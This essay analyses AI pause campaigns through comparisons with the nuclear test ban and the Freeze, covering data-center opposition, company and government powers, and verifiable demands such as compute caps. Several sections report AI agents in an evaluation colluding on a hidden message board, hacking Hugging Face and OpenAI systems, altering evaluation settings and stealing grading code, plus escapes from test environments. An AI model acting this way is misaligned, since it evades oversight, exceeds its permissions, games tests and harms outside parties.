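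The two themes that did best in the message test could be AI's equivalent of fallout, and harm to children feels closest to strontium-90. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine after conversations with a chatbot. Even the best-known open letters about AI risk had not increased searches that way. But these harms come from products already on sale, which a pause on more capable systems would leave running. A government could also respond with age limits and safer design without restricting frontier development.

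Job losses are more closely connected to a pause, because more capable systems can take over more kinds of work. But their cause is hard to trace. Someone who does not get hired can rarely tell whether AI was the reason, and no instrument can detect AI's role the way a Geiger counter detects radiation.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

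The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) quotes the company's account that on July 19 five agents, building on others' work, ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." California sued the company on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

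This resembles Castle Bravo. In both cases, an organization testing something powerful misjudged what would happen and affected outsiders beyond the boundary it had drawn. The connection to a pause is also close, because developers run such evaluations to find out what new systems can do, and halting work on more capable systems would remove much of the need for them.

In one respect the break-in suits campaigners better than fallout did, because it was a small instance of what pause campaigners fear, which is AI systems pursuing a goal by means that their developers did not allow and failed to notice in time. Most anti-nuclear campaigners feared a war, but strontium-90 was a by-product of testing, so someone could want clean milk without having an opinion about deterrence.

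According to Slovic, an accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause alarm far out of proportion to the damage if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but did enormous harm to the nuclear industry. An AI break-in could well cause the same reaction, because few people know how to judge whether it was a fluke.

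The break-in happened on company computers, and most people had nothing in their kitchens to throw away, as they did with the contaminated tuna. They also could not check what had happened for themselves. Families in St. Louis could mail in their children's baby teeth as evidence of fallout, whereas the company that runs AI agents holds the records of what the agents did, and outside investigators largely depend on its cooperation. A campaign built on such incidents has to ask people to trust experts about events they cannot observe, while the industry's own experts say they have fixed the problem.

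### Data centers

Data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI models, are the part of the industry that people can see. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

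Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that the issue went beyond local ballots and helped shape key races for Congress. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, list temporary halts to construction in places including San Francisco, New York State, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand. No AI pause group has won anything on this scale.

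Data centers are fairly comparable to fallout as a harm that reaches households. They can raise power bills, which customers see every month whether or not they use AI. But on dread, Slovic's first dimension, data centers are probably much closer to a highway or a warehouse than to fallout. A neighbor may hate the noise of the cooling equipment without expecting it to kill anyone.

Opposition to data centers is only loosely connected to a pause. Luccioni and LaCroix trace the building boom to the widespread belief that AI models improve as they get larger, which requires ever more computing power. If that belief is right, blocking enough data centers would slow frontier AI, even if voters opposed them for other reasons. But a town can refuse only its own site, and the developer can try the next county or another country. Limiting the total supply of computing power would require refusals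 in most of the places suitable for building.

The harm could also continue under a pause. Data centers run existing AI products as well as train new models, so they would still draw power and water if companies stopped developing more capable systems. By contrast, a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests meant no new fallout, and while the tests continued, there was no way to keep fallout out of milk.

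Opponents of data centers also don't necessarily want what pause campaigners want. In *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, McCoy (2026) presents the opposition as part of a struggle against the power of technology billionaires, and hopes that workers and communities will direct technology toward socially useful goals. A movement could achieve that while AI development continued. Luccioni and LaCroix are openly hostile to the pause campaigners' central concern, existential risk. They argue that talk of this risk advertises AI companies, since a product that might end civilization must be powerful, and that it distracts from current harms.

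Their suspicion of the companies' motives does not show that the danger is imaginary, and the July break-in is hard to dismiss as marketing. They are more persuasive when they argue that the protests confuse different targets. They note that at the same protests, some placards show killer robots and surveillance cameras while others give statistics about the water that chatbots use. A government can choose which of these complaints to answer, and water use is much easier to address than the development of frontier AI.

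### After the test ban

The 1963 treaty addressed only the visible harm, which then declined. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk reached its highest monthly average, 38 picocuries per gram of calcium, in June 1963, two months before the three governments signed the treaty. The average for the first half of 1964 was about 20, and Rosenthal found that it had settled at about 9 by 1967. It never returned to the negligible levels of the 1940s, but parents no longer saw it rise every year.

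Testing continued underground, out of sight. In all, the United States exploded 215 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, by the count of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and more than 800 underground, most of them after the treaty. Meyer concludes from the rise in the number of tests that arms control helped protect the arms race from protest. People who had joined the campaign over fallout in milk had got what they wanted, so those who had joined to end the arms race lost them as allies.

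Japan's government had done something similar at the end of 1954. Under American pressure, it raised the permitted radioactivity in tuna from 100 counts per minute to 500, then told local authorities to stop checking. The fish market recovered. Higuchi told Distillations that the contamination continued. Without the inspections, though, shoppers had much less to alarm them.

Could better-sited data centers have the same effect? Officials first tried better siting for nuclear tests, and it failed. After the Lucky Dragon incident, the US military enlarged the danger zone around Bikini from 57,000 square miles to 570,000. This kept fishing boats away from the explosions but could not contain debris that traveled around the world. Outside the tropics, the southwestern United States received the most fallout from the 1954 tests. No site was remote enough, so opponents of testing in St. Louis and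 Osaka had the same interest in ending the tests altogether.

A data center's nuisances are much easier to move. A company can build away from homes, recycle its cooling water and muffle its equipment. Power bills are harder to fix, because customers across a region share a grid, but a company can build its own power plant or pay the full cost of new lines. If the industry did all this, most of the complaints behind the November votes would weaken, and it could go on training the same models. The data-center revolt seems most likely to end this way, which would leave pause campaigners roughly where opponents of the arms race were in 1964. The campaigners would still gain some delay, because remote sites and private power plants take years to build, whereas the United States tested more often after moving its tests underground.

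For incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, the equivalent of moving nuclear tests underground is better containment. OpenAI and its competitors can run their evaluations on computers with no connection to the outside, and California's complaint about inadequate safeguards suggests that remedy. Containment would reduce the actual danger as well as the bad publicity, so it would serve the public better than underground testing did. Pause campaigners would reply that containment works only until a system is capable enough to defeat it, but they would find that harder to prove with fewer escapes in the news.

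The lack of a household harm like fallout is a handicap for the AI campaigns, but they could overcome it if people came to fear the main danger itself. The Freeze grew larger than the anti-nuclear campaign that fallout had helped. In 1982, almost two decades after strontium-90 in milk had peaked, it filled Central Park with people who were afraid of a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues think this was possible because many people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

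## Who could order an AI pause?

No single person could order a worldwide AI pause, but a small group of people could do it together. The heads of about half a dozen American companies run most frontier AI development, and the US president and Congress have authority over all of them. The Chinese government could stop most of the remaining development. Campaigners have more ways to reach the Americans in this group than opponents of nuclear weapons had to reach the officials who controlled the bomb. But the companies cannot safely agree on a pause among themselves, and President Donald Trump, who could do the most to impose one, prefers to let them regulate themselves.

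### Three governments in 1963

Three leaders had to agree to the test ban: US President John F. Kennedy, British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev. Their negotiators settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks in July 1963, and the US Senate approved it that September by 80 votes to 19. The treaty took effect without France and China, which refused to sign and later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

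Protesters could influence these leaders indirectly. Adlai Stevenson's 1956 campaign had shown that fallout could become an election issue. Macmillan, who faced large disarmament marches at home, pressed Kennedy for a treaty, so British protest had some influence in Washington. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and then helped organize the public campaign for Senate approval. Khrushchev did not face competitive elections, but he cared about opinion abroad.

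Meyer thinks that outside that small circle, even members of Congress could usually do no more than draw attention to the issue and encourage reformers inside the executive branch. The Senate's vote on treaties was an exception, but it only let senators block an agreement, not start one. The towns that voted for the Freeze had no power to stop any missiles.

AI companies are private businesses, so legislators, regulators and judges all have some authority over them. This gives AI pause campaigners an advantage that anti-nuclear campaigners lacked, but it also gives each official a reason to leave the decision to someone else.

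### September 12, 2026

The heads of AI companies have the most immediate control. They could slow development of their own models at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out, and some have. OpenAI head Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

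Pressure also came from inside the companies. In late July more than 1,100 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement saying that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

On September 12, days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective." He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

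In the essay, Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind. When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

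Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

The other company heads responded within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (also called xAI) builds frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Anthropic's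 public policy chief, Sarah Heck, then called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

In one weekend, the leaders of four of the main frontier developers publicly agreed that the technology was moving too fast, which no campaign had persuaded them to do as a group. They supported slowing development, not pausing it, although Musk had signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be."

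Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join them. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that he opposed a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. However, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement in July.

### What the companies have done since

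On September 29, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact between the government and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. It sets out four layers of checks on the companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves," which explains how an opponent of a slowdown like Zuckerberg could sign it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

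The promise about evaluators has produced the most visible results. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six got company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive details.

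That arrangement soon produced an awkward finding for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic probably wouldn't have published this two months after the company's chief executive called for slowing down. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking METR's judgment.

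Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair objection to a voluntary scheme, because METR can report that Anthropic is speeding up but cannot order the company to stop.

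Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, called on Congress to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it to help build better ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

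Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race where, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small next to METR's finding. A company working at double speed that lost six weeks in a year would still make about 1.8 years' progress at the old rate. This estimate is rough, because delaying one model's training doesn't stop all other work, but it suggests that Anthropic's voluntary measures have so far offset only a modest part of its acceleration.

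### Why the companies cannot simply agree

A company that slows down alone loses its lead to its competitors. They could avoid this by all slowing down together, but agreeing to do so is risky under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

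Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains why a voluntary pause might fall into that second group. To be credible, the pause needs to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, which would also let the public check it. But the more exactly competitors specify those terms, the more their pause looks like an agreement about when to bring products to market, and the greater the legal risk.

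On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit may well fail, because American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, not just of rivals saying similar things. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown. Felstead had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

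Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because existing law probably lets companies share test methods and incident reports. But a joint promise not to train a more capable model is much closer to limiting output.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

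A law requiring every company to stop would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Campaigners might win a delay from one company by marching on its offices, but a halt across the industry almost certainly has to come from a government.

### What governments can stop

The US president has already kept frontier models off the market. According to Fortune, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks in 2026, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So a president can act within weeks, without a new law. But these measures applied to releases. Export controls determine who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for stopping a company from training a model in its own data center. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous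 AI* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for the most serious risks.

Voters have less influence over Trump than they had over Reagan in 1982, because Trump cannot run again. Reagan's aides feared a backlash when he ran for reelection. Pressure on Trump has to come through Republicans who will be on the ballot in 2028, or through business leaders and officials whose advice he takes.

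Congress has the clearest authority to order a lasting pause, and here AI campaigners are much better placed than the Freeze was. Ending the arms race required a president willing to negotiate, but Congress could halt AI training in the United States by passing an ordinary law, with either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Members face the voters every two or six years and hold public meetings in their districts, so a few hundred organized constituents can get a member to listen.

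States had no say in nuclear policy, but they have led the regulation of AI. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run. The state can also sue, as it did over the Hugging Face break-in. A state that tried to order a pause would probably face a challenge in federal court, and companies could move their training elsewhere. Congress could also override state AI laws. Amodei opposes that in most areas, arguing that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

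Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or block their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

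The Commission cannot halt training in California, though losing European customers would hurt any company. Some lawyers also argue that the act's exemption for research covers the testing that led to the break-ins, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU's powers begin only when a company sells its model, which is later than pause campaigners want. The Commission answers to the European Parliament and to member governments, so protesters in Paris or Berlin have some influence on it.

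China's government could probably halt its own developers more quickly than the US government could, because it does not need to win a vote or a lawsuit. Western protesters can influence Beijing only through their own governments. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would fall far short of a pause, but it would give officials a channel for discussing one.

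The suppliers of advanced chips could affect every developer at once. Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Cutting off new chips would slow developers' growth but would not stop work on the chips they already own, and Nvidia's revenue depends on developers continuing to compete. Campaigns would therefore need to press the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments, which decide where these firms may sell.

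So far Washington has used chip controls against China, not to restrain American developers. Amodei supports three more bills of that kind, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Congress passed them, officials would know more about where advanced chips are, which would also make a later pause easier to enforce.

### Are the developers too scattered?

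An AI pause would apply only to frontier development, which involves few companies and people. This gives campaigners specific targets, though skeptics often say they have none because so many companies and programmers work on AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the executives at the White House meeting on September 29. Their companies do most of American frontier development and include its main chip supplier.

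The skeptics' best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, the ability that mattered in the July break-in.

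No government could recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. But a pause would apply to new models, and training one still takes an enormous number of chips and a company to pay for them. The makers of Kimi and Ergo are as easy to identify as Anthropic is. Open-weight developers therefore lengthen the list of companies that a pause must cover, perhaps from half a dozen to a dozen or more, including several in China.

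A partial pause would be less effective for AI than it was for nuclear testing, because open-weight models are only a short way behind closed ones. The test ban could leave out France and China because their few tests did not cancel the benefit of stopping American and Soviet ones. If the leading American AI companies stopped and everyone else carried on at the present rate, the best open-weight model would match today's closed ones by about March 2027 and could then pass them. Campaigners have only a few developers to stop, but they need to stop nearly all of them.

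### Real division or a bid to write the rules?

Many critics think the September calls were a business strategy. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Trent argues that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market debut in November, after warning prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

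Some of the companies' behavior is hard to explain that way. A company that only wanted rules that suited it would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit its liability. Amodei opposes broad preemption of state laws and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. The six-week delay hurt Anthropic somewhat, as did admitting evaluators who later contradicted its public image. OpenAI postponed its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions," though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

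Company leaders are most likely motivated by both real concern and self-interest. They can fear what they are building and still prefer a slowdown that leaves them ahead. Their motives may not matter much to a protest movement at first. When Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree in public about whether the industry can keep its products safe, voters have a reason to doubt official reassurances. Elite division helped the nuclear campaigns in the same way.

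However, the division is of limited use to pause campaigners. Unlike the shut-out experts in Meyer's account, Amodei still has access to the White House and a frontier model in development, and he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He needs public support for a national testing law rather than a halt. If Congress passed such a law, many frightened people would reasonably conclude that someone was now managing the danger, and the campaigns would have to persuade them that the law was not enough.

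## Is there an AI demand as clear and checkable as a test ban?

No current AI demand is as clear and checkable as the test ban. Short slogans such as "Freeze AI Now" don't specify what has to stop, and the newest technical limits depend on numbers that only the companies can measure. A cap on the computation used to train a model comes closest because outsiders can count chips and buildings, but the amount of computation is becoming a less reliable indicator of how dangerous a model is.

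### Why outsiders could check a test ban

The test ban required three governments to stop one activity, and each could check for itself whether the others had. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles that drift across borders. In September 1949, filters on an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up debris from the first Soviet test, which Moscow had not announced. The 1963 treaty has no provision for inspectors because tests in the air could be detected without them.

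Underground tests were much harder to detect. They release little debris, so the main sign at a distance is ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause. Seismologists can tell the two apart when the signal is strong. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station first records a push. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. When the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement, so a small bomb looks like one of the many small earthquakes each year.

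In summer 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could police a ban on explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. They had good data from only one underground test, the small American test Rainier. More American tests that October produced weaker signals than expected, and US scientists raised the threshold to about 20 kilotons. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a large enough cavity could weaken an explosion's signal a hundredfold or more. Soviet negotiators, who had considered the technical question settled, objected to reopening it.

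The United States proposed to solve this with on-site inspections, in which a team would visit the source of a suspicious tremor and look for evidence of a bomb. It first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and had come down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered two or three and later withdrew the offer. The governments then left underground tests out of the ban and prohibited the tests they could already detect.

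The dispute also led the US government to fund a large seismology research program to find out whether a full ban could work. That research later made small explosions much easier to identify. So a demand can be worth making before anyone knows how to check it, if governments take it seriously enough to fund the research.

### Forsberg's call

Randall Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons and on missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

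The call was bilateral for strategic as well as political reasons. By 1980 the two arsenals were roughly equal, so Forsberg could argue that stopping together would leave neither side behind. A unilateral halt would have invited the objection that the other side would pull ahead. Forsberg also argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a treaty full of ceilings and exceptions. If a treaty allows 100 new missiles, inspectors have to count them, but under a freeze any new missile is a violation.

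That argument was stronger for some parts of the freeze than for others. Seismometers could detect most tests, and satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, but neither could observe warhead production, which took place indoors. The Reagan administration said that a freeze could not be adequately verified and would lock in Soviet advantages. Millions of Americans voted for a freeze anyway. Imperfect verification evidently did not prevent a mass movement, though it gave officials a respectable reason to reject a freeze.

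Together, the test ban and the Freeze suggest four tests for an AI demand:

- Can a supporter say it in one sentence?
- Does it name an act, and someone who must stop doing it?
- Can outsiders observe whether that person or organization has complied?
- Is a partial version worth having?

The first test matters most for recruiting supporters, and observable compliance for reaching an agreement. The test ban passed all four tests. Compliance with the Freeze would have been harder to observe, but its supporters could still count every missile not built as a gain.

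### From a six-month pause to a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known pause demand in March 2023. In an open letter, it asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. This is still among the best-worded AI demands, because it fits in a sentence and specifies what must stop, who must stop and for how long.

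Compliance with the letter was hard to check because the letter set no measure of "more powerful" and outsiders could not see what the labs were training. That April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was doing other work on top of GPT-4. Outsiders could not tell whether that work broke the letter's terms. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and all went on to build stronger models.

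In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so. This demand is even easier to explain, and it doesn't ask anyone to give up the AI they already use. However, it prohibits an outcome rather than the steps toward it. Developers might not know which training run would produce superintelligence, and an inspector could confirm a violation only after it had happened.

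### The Sanders-Casar bill

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several AI company employees endorsed the bill.

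The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test the second part directly. The sponsors partly deal with this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

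Evaluators can test for those abilities, which makes the ban much easier to apply. But the list may cover too much. Some current models can deceive people, so a strict reading could outlaw products that millions of people use, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. A loose reading would leave the department to decide how much deception is too much, and companies would lobby hard over that decision.

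Compliance with the bill would be easier to check than compliance with what the open letters ask for. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, so officials would know about a project before it produced anything. A company could still hide a project, but its engineers would risk prison, and any of them could report it.

The bill would also be worth having without the ban, because a department with the power to see plans and refuse approvals could later enforce a stricter limit. The bill would also make the department work with the State Department on international agreements. That partly answers critics who told Casar they opposed a mandatory pause in the United States alone.

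The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Fortune reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach." If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

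### "Freeze AI Now"

"Freeze AI Now" is the easiest AI demand to chant, but a freeze could apply to training new models, releasing them, using them at work or building data centers, and each of these would involve different companies and laws. Irreplaceable promoted its October walkout with complaints about lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and climate damage, and with warnings that AI could kill everyone. That range of concerns helps explain how nurses, climate activists and youth groups came to share a slogan.

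The Nuclear Freeze also had a short slogan and a varied coalition, but anyone who asked what it meant could read Forsberg's four-page proposal. Without an equally well-known definition of an AI pause, officials can choose the meaning that is easiest for them to satisfy. They might pause a few data center permits and say they had responded to the campaign.

A government could respond similarly to the marchers in London on December 5, who asked for democratic oversight and regulation of AI. That demand concerns how decisions are made, not what they should be, so a government could say it already had such a policy. The Trump administration, for example, could point to its voluntary accord with the companies. Pull the Plug's call for legally binding citizens' assemblies is more specific, since anyone can see whether a government has set one up, but an assembly might vote against a pause.

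### Caps on training computation

Training an AI model takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several laws already use the total number of operations to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (100 trillion trillion), but unlike a cap, it does not forbid anyone to train them.

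"Train nothing larger than this" is a clear demand that prohibits a specific act. There is also a physical basis for checking it, because large training runs need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Its main defect is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer computing operations.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose a law caps training at 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, after two years, or three halvings, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passed. To keep the original limit on capability, legislators would have to cut the cap to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations.

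Progress is probably faster now, since AI systems do part of the research. The doubled speed that METR found at Anthropic was in task performance, so applying it to training efficiency is only a rough assumption. If the halving time fell to four months, there would be six halvings in two years, and the cap would be 64 times looser.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish showed that this is already a practical problem. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that rules relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had not covered the Hugging Face break-in. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

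That tenfold cut would offset about 27 months of algorithmic progress at the older rate, or about 13 months at the doubled rate. A cap could still work if the law lowered it on a schedule or let a regulator adjust it. Campaigners could then demand "no larger than this, and less each year," which is still short enough for a placard.

### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring what a model has learned instead of how much computation went into it. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text, which is called pretraining, and perplexity measures how badly they predict it. For each piece of a test text, evaluators record the probability p that the model gave it based on the preceding text. They average −ln p over the whole text to get the loss, L, and the perplexity is e^L. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, while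 a model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, puts the score at roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed level until they can better understand and monitor their models.

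Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles those details, the proposal gives campaigners nothing specific to demand.

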